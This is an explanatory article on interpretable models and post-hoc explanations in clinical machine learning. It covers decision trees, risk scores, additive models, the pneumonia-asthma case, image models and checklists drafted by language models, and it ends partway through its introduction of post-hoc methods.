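# Inherently interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and traceable data in clinical machine learning

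## What it means to explain a clinical prediction

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a health outcome from facts about a patient. Diagnostic models estimate whether a condition is already present, and prognostic models estimate whether it will occur later. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis* gives the everyday examples of the Wells' score, which estimates the risk that a patient arriving at hospital has a clot in a deep vein, and QRISK3, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease. Machine learning, in which a program fits the model to the records of past patients, has helped increase the number of these models. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites one review that counted 606 models related to covid-19.

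Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow the computation, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. To avoid this, developers can build an inherently interpretable (or "ante-hoc") model, whose structure shows how it computes each prediction. Alternatively, they can train an opaque model and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of its behaviour. Post-hoc methods dominate the AI systems now in clinical use, according to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

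### From the hospital record to the screen

An invented patient, aged 72, is on a general ward. The latest blood lactate is 3.0 mmol/L, and the record holds four lactate tests from the past 24 hours. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and doctors usually regard a value above about 2 mmol/L as raised. The hospital runs a model that predicts deterioration, a sudden worsening that substantially raises the patient's short-term risk of death or serious harm. Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate in this way, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*.

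The model receives numbers drawn from the patient's record, not the record as a doctor would read it. The laboratory's analyser sends each result to the record with a time and a unit. A program then finds the latest lactate value, counts the lactate tests in the past day and calculates the patient's age from the date of birth. Each of these numbers is a feature, one input to the model. The model turns the features into a score, and other software compares the score with a threshold to determine whether to send an alert. The data pipeline is the whole chain of steps from the analyser to the alert.

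Stanford Hospital runs a pipeline of this kind using the Epic Deterioration Index, a product of the records company Epic. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied the index there in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Every 15 minutes, the software takes 31 clinical measures from the patient's record and computes a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches 65, the software alerts the patient's nurse and physician, who then meet and go through a checklist of possible causes.

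The Epic index, which hundreds of hospitals have adopted since 2017, is a form of logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so anyone with the weights could check a prediction by hand. But *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* notes that the model is proprietary. It is a black box because its details are secret, and understanding it would not require a better explanation method.

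The count of four lactate tests describes what the staff did and only indirectly what is happening in the patient's body, but it can still predict well. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, the presence of an order was associated with the odds of survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the orders predicted three-year survival more accurately than the results did. Some developers now use such traces on purpose. The CONCERN team, in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, treats patterns in how clinicians use the record as signs that they are worried.

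### How it works, why this output, and whether it is right

A doctor who asks for an explanation of a model's alert may want to know how the model works overall, why it gave this patient this score, or whether the score is right. Each question needs different evidence, and a good answer to one may not help answer the others.

A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all patients, while a local explanation covers one patient or very similar patients. The difference matters most when the model is complicated. The formula of a simple linear model holds for every patient, but Watson (2021), in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, points out that a straight-line approximation to a curved model fits best near the chosen patient and is generally uninformative about patients very different from them. For example, "Four lactate tests raised this score" may be true for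 the 72-year-old but false for a 30-year-old.

Statisticians check whether the score is right by comparing predictions with what happened to patients. They measure discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who deteriorate above those who do not, and calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model gives a hundred patients a 30% risk, about thirty should deteriorate. A single case is weak evidence, because our patient could recover even if a predicted risk of 30% was right.

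A readable score can be more or less accurate than an opaque one. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 hospital stays. It measured discrimination by the AUROC, on which guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. eCART, an opaque machine-learning model, did best at 0.895. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up without a computer, reached 0.829 and beat the Epic index at 0.808. Even eCART's warnings at the high-risk threshold were usually wrong, since only 23.3% were followed by transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours. Even if we had a perfectly clear explanation of why our patient triggered an alert, the alert could well be false.

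*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the philosopher Sullivan's idea of "link uncertainty", the gap between a model's predictions and the world it is meant to describe. Sullivan holds that people can learn about the world from a model whose inner workings they do not understand, provided that scientific evidence connects the model to what it models. For a deterioration score, that evidence would have to come from patients rather than from inspecting the code.

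### Where ante-hoc ends and post-hoc begins

Researchers use "ante-hoc" in several ways. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, report that it can mean explaining how developers built the model, including its input data. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) separates models that are simple from the start from those that developers redesign to be explainable, and reserves "inherently interpretable" for the simple ones. It acknowledges that other authors do not make this distinction.

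Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, go further and argue that the line itself is blurred. Their starting point is that somebody has to do the understanding. A model is transparent if people can inspect its parts and its arithmetic. It is comprehensible only if a particular audience can work out from those parts what they need to know. They borrow a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

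Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Context)

The vertical bar means "given". A person or an algorithm has to reason about the transparent model, given the setting and what the audience already knows. The explanation fails if any of these is missing. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a short linear model whose inputs are embeddings, the strings of numbers that neural networks produce from text or images. The sum is easy to follow, but nobody knows what the inputs represent.

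A decision tree is a good test of this because almost everyone considers trees interpretable. A tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no splits until each patient reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. Here is an invented tree with five leaves.

| Latest lactate (mmol/L) | Further conditions | Predicted risk of deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Under 70 | 2% |
| Below 2.5 | 70 or over | 14% |
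| 2.5 or above | Fewer than three lactate tests in 24 hours | 8% |
| 2.5 or above | Three or more tests, under 70 | 24% |
| 2.5 or above | Three or more tests, 70 or over | 30% |

The table is the entire model, so it is also a complete global explanation. The local explanation is that our patient falls in the bottom row, and neither explanation requires other software.

Yet the tree is easy to misread. Bell and colleagues, whose 2022 study Sokol and Vogt cite, found that users shown a tree tend to take the feature at the first split, or root, for the most important one, which is not necessarily correct. Here the root is lactate, but the number of tests matters most for our patient. With two tests instead of four, the risk would fall by 22 points to 8%. With a lactate of 2.0, it would fall by 16 points to 14%, and with an age of 65, by only 6 points.

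The third row is harder to explain, because it shows a lower risk for a patient with raised lactate and few tests than for an older patient with normal lactate. A plausible reason is that staff repeat the test when they are worried, so few tests suggest that nobody was worried. The tree does not include this information. A reader who lacks it might understand every line of the model and still conclude that cancelling blood tests protects patients.

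A tree with 500 leaves has 499 splits, where the small tree had four. Even in the most compact arrangement, some patients must pass through nine of them, because eight levels of yes-or-no splits can separate only 256 groups. A path of nine conditions is still readable. A clinician could check that our patient meets each of them, and some would merge, since "above 2.0" and "above 2.5" amount to "above 2.5". But nobody can keep 500 rules in mind, and Sokol and Vogt recall the psychologist George Miller's estimate that working memory holds about seven items. The local question therefore still has a short answer, but the answer to the global question is hundreds of lines long, and a dangerous rule could go unnoticed anywhere in it. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) accordingly treats models as intrinsically interpretable only when they meet conditions on size.

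An algorithm can extract our patient's path from the large tree, or list every leaf where a higher lactate lowers the risk. These explanations are post-hoc in the sense that they are produced after training, but they are exact because they come directly from the tree. Sokol and Vogt therefore care more about where an explanation's information comes from than about when it is produced. They call an explanation endogenous if it draws directly on the model and the model's own features, and exogenous if it relies on a second model or a different representation of the data.

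Their paper takes a position and, apart from Bell's result, offers little experimental evidence about what readers understand. Its argument still holds for the tree, and it undercuts the belief that choosing a decision tree, or an additive model that sums separate contributions from each feature, is enough to make a prediction understandable. A large tree still has an advantage over a neural network, because the tree always has an exact path to extract.

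### Faithful, convincing and useful

An explanation that doesn't come from the model's own structure can be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often conflate: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose the screen beside our patient's score read "raised lactate in an older patient suggests poor circulation". Most doctors would find this plausible, but if the model were the five-leaf tree, the explanation would be unfaithful because it leaves out the feature that mattered most.

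Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that claims of inherent interpretability need to be verified. They expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, so they prefer to ask how faithful it is, and for which models and inputs. That is a fair standard for feature attributions such as SHAP, which divide a prediction among the features.

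Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful explanation can also be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

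A hospital wants appropriate reliance from those users, meaning that they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. It adds that people who accept everything from an accurate system may score well, but they are complying with it rather than relying on it appropriately.

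Figures from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) show how an overall score can hide this. The AI in that experiment was correct on 75% of trials. Participants using one version of the interface followed 67.8% of its correct advice and overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice. With another version, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. The overall share of appropriate responses, weighted by how often the AI was correct, is about 62% for the first version and 67% for the second, even though participants using the second were more compliant and caught fewer errors.

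### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Developers need explanations to find faults. The best-known case is a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues reported that the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. But the model was supposed to help decide whom to admit, and it would have marked some of the most vulnerable patients as safe to send home. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone could not have explained this prediction. Explaining it also required knowing how the hospitals had treated the patients in the data.

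In patient care, a useful explanation often describes the model's limits. For example, a doctor who knows that a skin-cancer model works only on good photographs can disregard its output for a blurred one, and fully understanding the algorithm would not change that decision. In surveys reviewed by Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, physicians wanted to know which clinical features count, in what setting the model works, how uncertain it is and what the output implies for their patient. In one set of interviews, doctors wanted more explanation when the model disagreed with their judgement.

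In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 31 of 42 respondents thought it important for a provider to explain how a decision based on an AI result was made. Legislators have taken up this idea as a "right to explanation". *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025) examines that right through Quebec's Law 5 on health information.

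People disagree about how much explanation patients are owed. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records the objection that informed consent has only ever required telling patients a treatment's risks and benefits, not how it works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for many years without knowing exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Defenders of explanation reply that telling patients how a doctor reached a diagnosis respects their dignity and may help them accept it. The anaesthetic comparison seems sound, but it depends on doctors having known the drugs' risks and benefits. A hospital that relies on this comparison owes patients comparable evidence about its model's risks and benefits.

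Much of the research serves only the developer. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review, found that every study it included aimed its explanations at technical audiences.

Auditors and regulators need records they can inspect later, when the patient has gone home and the model may have changed. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* suggests audit trails and explanation reports as evidence of compliance with the European Union's AI Act. For our patient, an auditor would want the model version, the score, the alert and the clinician's response. The auditor would also want the lineage of the inputs (a record of where each value came from), because a count of four lactate tests might mean four blood samples or two that the pipeline counted twice.

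## Building a model that can be read directly

Most readable models for tables of patient data work by addition. The most familiar is logistic regression, the method behind the Epic index:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The features are x₁, x₂ and so on, β₁ and β₂ are their weights, and β₀ is the starting value, or intercept. The odds are the chance that the patient deteriorates divided by the chance that they do not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Statisticians add on this scale because a sum can be any number, whereas a risk must be between 0 and 1. The software then converts the log-odds to a risk by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

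A computer fits the model by searching for the weights with the lowest logistic loss, a penalty that grows when the model gives a low risk to patients who deteriorated or a high risk to patients who did not. Developers often also penalize large weights, which shrinks the weights of features that contribute little.

Suppose a model of this kind scores the invented 72-year-old. Its intercept is −4.0, and each lactate test adds 0.2.

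| Step | Adds | Running log-odds | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −4.0 | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Age 72 | +0.6 | −3.4 | 3.2% |
| Latest lactate 3.0 mmol/L | +1.2 | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| Four lactate tests | +0.8 | −1.4 | 19.8% |

The five-leaf tree gave the same patient 30%. Both models are readable, but we could not tell from reading them which estimate is closer to the truth.

The percentage points in the last column depend on the order of the contributions. The four tests seem to add 9.8 points, but they would have added only 2.1 if they had come straight after the intercept. In either position they add 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Contributions add up in log-odds, not in percentages, and few clinicians think in log-odds.

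### Scores that people can add in their heads

A scoring system replaces the weights with small whole numbers. CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with the heart rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose those points, while developers of other scores fit a logistic regression and round its weights.

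In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) compared ways of building scores on six public datasets and found that rounding can make a score much worse. In data on a bank's marketing calls, simple rounding turned every weight into zero, so the model gave every customer the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. Developers often avoid this by multiplying all the weights by a constant before they round, which keeps people in roughly the right order but distorts the probabilities. For example, doubling our patient's log-odds from −1.4 to −2.8 would cut the predicted risk from 19.8% to 5.7%. In data on released prisoners, a score built by rescaling and rounding ranked people almost as well as the best alternative (an AUROC of 0.692 against 0.699), but its predicted risks were off by 24.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for the alternative.

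Ustun and Rudin's own method, RiskSLIM, does not simply round the weights of a finished regression. It searches among whole-number weights for the score that minimises

average logistic loss + C₀ × (number of features used)

where C₀ sets the price of each extra feature. Developers can add conditions, such as a maximum of six features or a rule that earlier seizures may never lower the risk. The possible scores are far too numerous to try one by one. The algorithm therefore splits them into groups, calculates the lowest loss that each group could contain, and discards any group that cannot beat the best score found so far. If it can discard everything else, it has proved that no better score exists under those conditions. A team whose score then performs badly on its own data knows that its conditions are too strict, and that more searching would not help.

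With at most five features, RiskSLIM had the best calibration on five of the six datasets and the best AUROC on five. Only one dataset was clinical, with 961 mammogram records. On that dataset, the rescaled score had a very slightly higher AUROC than RiskSLIM (0.846 against 0.843), but its calibration error was 16.2%, against 5.0% for RiskSLIM.

Hospitals supplied a more demanding test. Some patients in intensive care have seizures that only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can detect. Working with Massachusetts General Hospital, researchers used RiskSLIM to build a seizure score called 2HELPS2B from 5,427 recordings at 41 hospitals, with 87 candidate features. The score gives two points for brief rhythmic discharges and one point for each of the following:

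- an earlier seizure
- isolated epilepsy-like discharges
- certain repeating patterns, mostly on one side of the brain
- extra fast or sharp activity on top of those patterns
- any repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) then tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres.

| Score | Predicted risk of seizure | Observed, original data | Observed, new patients |
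|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

This is a good result for a score simple enough to fit on a card. The average calibration error rose only from 2.7% to 4.0%, and the AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.804. The table also shows a limitation of using whole numbers. Every figure in the predicted column follows from one formula, log-odds = score − 3, and RiskSLIM's mammogram score produces the same sequence of percentages. Patients with two points had seizures 34% of the time in both groups, but the model predicts 27%, and a model restricted to whole numbers cannot change that prediction without changing the others.

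In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) have since applied the score to 670 routine recordings in Taiwan, most only 20 to 30 minutes long. The rate of later seizures rose from 12% for recordings that scored one point to 100% for those that scored four or more, although only five recordings scored that high.

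Anyone can follow the arithmetic of 2HELPS2B, but only someone trained to read an EEG can tell whether a pattern is present. After the first version, the hospital's doctors asked for a score with at most four features, partly because some items might require them to check many patterns. A scoring system can also change abruptly at its thresholds. CHADS₂ scores age the same at 40 and 74, then adds a full point at 75.

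### Rule lists and short trees

A rule list replaces the sum with a series of conditions, and the first one that fits the patient gives the prediction. Here is an invented list for deterioration:

1. If the latest lactate is 4.0 or above, the risk is 45%.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is 70 or over and has had three or more lactate tests, the risk is 25%.
3. Otherwise, if the latest lactate is 2.5 or above, the risk is 9%.
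4. Otherwise, the risk is 3%.

Our patient matches the second line, so the list stops there. The appeal of these models is that the reason for a prediction is short and in ordinary language. But a hurried reader may take the third line to mean that any patient with a lactate above 2.5 has a 9% risk, when it covers only patients who did not match the first two lines. Each line depends on all those above it, so a list of thirty rules is much harder to understand than thirty separate facts.

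For this reason, methods for fitting rule lists are designed to keep them short. The Bayesian Rule Lists method, from *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015), starts with a large set of candidate rules mined from the data. It then calculates how probable each ordered list is, given the data and a prior preference for few rules with few conditions. A longer list is rated more probable only if its better fit to the patient data outweighs that preference. The method produced an alternative to CHADS₂ for predicting stroke risk that was about as accurate as the leading algorithms of the time.

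Decision trees are usually fitted greedily. The algorithm tries every feature and every threshold, keeps the split that best separates patients who had the outcome from those who did not, and repeats the process in each branch. It never revisits a split to check whether a worse first split would have allowed a better second one, so it can miss combinations of features that matter only together.

Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, tried to solve this problem with a neural network. They trained the network on patient data, looked for rules among its internal numbers, identified the original features that drove those numbers, and fitted a small decision tree to those features. They scored each rule by the average of its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and its specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly excludes),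 so guessing scores 0.5. The translated rules beat ordinary tree rules on five of six datasets. On a diabetes survey of 253,680 people, the score rose from 0.532 with ordinary rules to 0.758 with translated ones. The translated rules use the same kind of plain measurements as the ordinary ones, so the ordinary search had missed information that was already in the data.

On their heart-disease data, rules written in the network's internal numbers scored 0.985, but no clinician could have read them. Translating them into conditions on ordinary measurements lowered the score to 0.717. The readable rules are a new model with its own accuracy, and they do not describe how the network reached its answers.

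### Curves instead of weights

Logistic regression assumes that each step in a feature has the same effect. A rise in body temperature from 36 to 37 °C would then count as much as a rise from 40 to 41 °C. A generalized additive model drops this assumption and gives each feature a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each single-feature f is a curve fitted to the data, and the model uses the curve's height at the patient's value. Optional two-feature terms, such as f₁₂, capture interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, and can be plotted as heat maps. In our patient's sum, the 1.2 for lactate would be the height of the lactate curve at 3.0, and the rest of the arithmetic would stay the same.

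Developers can fit the curves with very small decision trees that each use only one feature. The algorithm adds the trees one after another, so that each corrects some of the remaining error, and the trees for a given feature add up to its curve. It then ranks all pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best few. Repeating the process on random resamples of the patients shows how much each curve varies. Explainable boosting machines, the best-known modern version, work this way.

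Additive models normally take one value per feature, but hospital records include measurements that change over time. *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways* (Zilker, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2024) extends additive models to such records with a network called PatWay-Net. It gives each fixed feature, such as sex, its own small neural network. For changing measurements, it uses a recurrent network, which reads values in order, and limits how features can mix within it. On records of patients with suspected sepsis at one Dutch hospital, PatWay-Net predicted admission to intensive care with an AUROC 7.3% higher than logistic regression and 1.2% higher than XGBoost, a popular opaque method.

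### Pneumonia and asthma

The case that made additive models well known in medicine began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients at low risk of death, so that hospitals could treat them at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of dying.

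The rule reflected the intensive care that these patients usually received. The team knew several ways to correct the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthma patients, but chose logistic regression because they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing.

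Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to one of the project's datasets with an additive model. It held 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and 46 features. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also built a model of readmission to hospital within 30 days, with 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 features. The AUROCs were:

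| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model performed essentially as well as the opaque models on both tasks. On the pneumonia data, the old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, and the additive model closed most of that gap.

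The asthma effect appeared again, this time as a graph that anyone could look at. The researchers could set the term to zero, or an expert could redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Every curve is centred to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the overall level of predicted risk about the same.

However, the expert cannot determine from the data how high to draw the new line, because few asthma patients in the data went without the extra care. The corrected model may well look slightly less accurate on asthma patients in old test records, since they received the same intensive treatment. The edit is right only because the model will be used to decide who should get that treatment.

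In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to a fault in the data. The records had no values between 40 and 120 and showed a zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not thought a normal heart rate worth entering.

In the original project, readable models revealed the pattern, and the team inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too. The logistic regression that the team preferred had also learned it. Readability let people find and fix the error, but did not prevent it. People often retell the story as the discovery of a black box's mistake, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* does (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

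### When a readable term misleads

Caruana and colleagues' readmission model contains more than 4,000 terms. Nobody can study that many graphs, so they suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk. They estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. As with the 500-leaf tree, a reader can follow a single case but could miss an error like the asthma one elsewhere in the model.

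Sorting terms by their contribution can also mislead when features overlap. One patient in the study had a predicted readmission risk of 93%. The top four terms were the numbers of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last six months and in the last three, and they added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds. A stay last month counts in all four. Together they add about 1.1, which triples the odds, but the display splits the effect of this patient's frequent hospital stays into four smaller terms. With a few more overlapping counts, each term could have ranked below some unrelated feature.

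Overlap between features can also reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose a model uses both the latest lactate and the highest lactate of the past day, which are equal for most patients. One version gives both values a weight of 0.6 for every mmol/L above 2. Another gives the latest value 2.0 and the highest −0.8. When the two values are equal, both versions add 1.2 per mmol/L, so they fit the data almost equally well. But for a patient whose lactate peaked at 5.0 and is now 3.0, the first version adds 2.4 and the second subtracts 0.4. The second version seems to show that a high peak is good for the patient. A doctor could make sense of this, since a patient whose lactate has fallen from a peak may be recovering. That explanation could be true, or the negative weight could be an accident of fitting, and it is impossible to tell which from the weights alone.

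This also complicates the asthma repair. If developers remove asthma and retrain the model, related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease may take over part of its effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing any feature can change the other graphs in this way, so someone has to recheck the related terms after each edit.

The most tempting mistake is to read a term as a cause. As with the five-leaf tree, ordering two lactate tests instead of four would lower our patient's predicted risk, here from 19.8% to 14.2%, but would not make the patient healthier. A subtler case occurs in the readmission model, where a very high number of outpatient visits lowers the predicted risk because many of the patients with 100 to 200 visits a year come in for regular dialysis. The term correctly describes how the model computes its prediction, but it is not evidence that booking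 more appointments would prevent readmissions.

### Images: prototypes and concepts

None of these methods works directly on a photograph or a scan, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. For images, researchers have built neural networks that must base their predictions on things a person can recognise.

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of old ones. It converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers. During training, it learns a fixed set of prototypes, which are lists of the same kind. Training pulls patches towards the prototypes of their own diagnosis and pushes them away from the others. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from the training images, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. To classify a new scan, the network measures how similar its patches are to each prototype, then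 adds up the weighted similarities. The radiologist sees a region of the scan beside a region from an earlier patient's scan, with a similarity score.

The final sum can be read as easily as a logistic regression, but the similarities that go into it cannot. The network represents each patch as a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Two lists can be close because of brightness, texture or the make of the scanner, but a radiologist who sees two similar shadows will naturally assume that the network matched the shadows. Conversely, a change that no person would notice, such as heavier image compression, can move a patch far from its prototype. The picture shows which patches the network compared, but not what they had in common. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether such pictures help them make decisions.

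A concept bottleneck model uses words instead of pictures. One part of the network looks at a chest X-ray and estimates named findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A second, simpler part computes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Developers need training images that experts have labelled with the findings as well as the diagnosis, which is expensive. They can train the two parts separately or together, and in joint training they minimise

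diagnosis loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how strictly the estimates must match the experts' labels. The design has one attraction that prototypes lack. A radiologist who disagrees that there is fluid can change that estimate and see what happens to the diagnosis.

But each estimate is a decimal, which can carry extra information. Suppose the network gives "enlarged heart" a value of 0.91 on X-rays from portable machines and 0.97 on the rest. Any reader would take both to mean yes, but the second part of the network can use the difference to identify patients who were too ill to leave the ward and raise their predicted risk. Joint training with a small λ encourages this, because anything that improves the diagnosis lowers the total loss. It also makes the radiologist's corrections unreliable, since replacing 0.91 with 1 removes the extra information and may change the diagnosis for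 a reason unrelated to the heart. Developers can prevent this by passing on only a yes or a no, but they may lose accuracy if the named findings leave out something relevant to the diagnosis.

### Scores and rules drafted by language models

Every method above selects from features that somebody has already prepared. RiskSLIM can determine whether "lung function below 50%" should add a point to the score, but it does not create new features such as "lung function has fallen 15% from its best in five years". Researchers have started to use large language models to create them.

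*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that produces checklists in which every item is worth one point. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, proposes rules in a restricted format. It receives descriptions of the data and summary statistics but no individual patient records. Ordinary software then tests each rule and rejects those that predict too poorly or overlap too much with rules it has already accepted. A second language-model agent removes rules that make no clinical sense, a third assembles the checklist, and the software chooses the threshold for high risk.

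On eight prediction tasks from two American collections of hospital records, the average AUROCs were:

| Method | What it produces | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | One-point checklist | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | Whole-number score | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | Whole-number score | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | One-point checklist | 0.62 |

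AgentScore's average is impressive for such a restricted format, although the method beat all three other scoring methods in the table on only three of the eight tasks. The software's tests matter more than the language model's medical knowledge. When the model wrote checklists without those tests, the average fell to 0.59.

Eighteen clinicians also compared four of AgentScore's checklists with scores from FasterRisk and were asked to assume that both were equally accurate. They judged the AgentScore checklist easier to use at the bedside in 71% of comparisons. The study measured their preferences but did not test whether they understood the checklists correctly.

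One of the published checklists shows why that would be worth testing. It estimates the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, partly from FEV₁, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second as a percentage of the normal value. It gives one point each for a 15% decline from the five-year best, an FEV₁ of 50% or less, an FEV₁ of 30% or less, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. Anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or less also meets the 50% criterion, so a very low FEV₁ is enough by itself to make a patient high-risk. A reader could easily miss this because each item is worth only one point.

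*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the language model write a small program of if-then rules. The model starts with statistics from the training data and its own medical knowledge, drafts a program, checks which patients the program gets wrong, and makes small edits. The software keeps every working version, so an auditor can follow how a rule changed and why.

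The proposed method's clearest gains came when data were scarce or imbalanced. In one set of critical-care records, it was the only method that still recognised more than 40% of both the positive and the negative cases when one group outnumbered the other by 50 to 1 in training. With ten training patients from that dataset, it achieved an F1 score of 0.685, compared with 0.520 for CORELS, an established rule-list method. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a model catches with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

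However, F1 can be misleadingly high for a model that flags too many patients. Half the test patients in these comparisons were positive, so a program that calls everyone positive would score 0.667. In predicting depression from blood chemistry, the best of seven language-model set-ups scored 0.664. That program's rules were completely open to inspection, but it did little better than calling everyone positive, catching 90% of the people with depression and correctly clearing only 19% of those without it.

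## Explaining a model after it has been trained

Post-hoc methods explain an opaque model, such as a deep neural network or a forest of hundreds of trees, without changing it. They either run the model on altered inputs or examine its internal numbers, then build an explanation from the results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that the method, rather than the model, therefore produces the explanation.

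Methods that need only inputs and outputs are model-agnostic. They work on any model that the analyst can run, including one whose owner keeps the details secret. Model-specific methods need access to the model's internal workings. The main methods suit different data and answer different questions:

| Method | Usual clinical data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Tables, text, images | Which features move the prediction for patients close to this one? |
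| SHAP | Tables | How do the features share the gap between this prediction and the average one? |
| Grad-CAM and other saliency maps | Scans and photographs | Which parts of the image raised the score for this diagnosis? |
| Counterfactuals | Tables | What small change would have altered the output? |
| Anchors | Tables, text | Which conditions are enough to keep the output the same? |
| Similar cases | Images | Which earlier patients does the model represent in a similar way? |
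| Written rationales | Reports, notes, images | How could someone put the reasons into words? |

Suppose an opaque model predicts deterioration from only two features, the latest lactate value and the number of lactate tests. For the invented 72-year-old, it gives these predictions:

| Features known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Lactate only | 20% |
| Test count only | 14% |
| Both | 34% |

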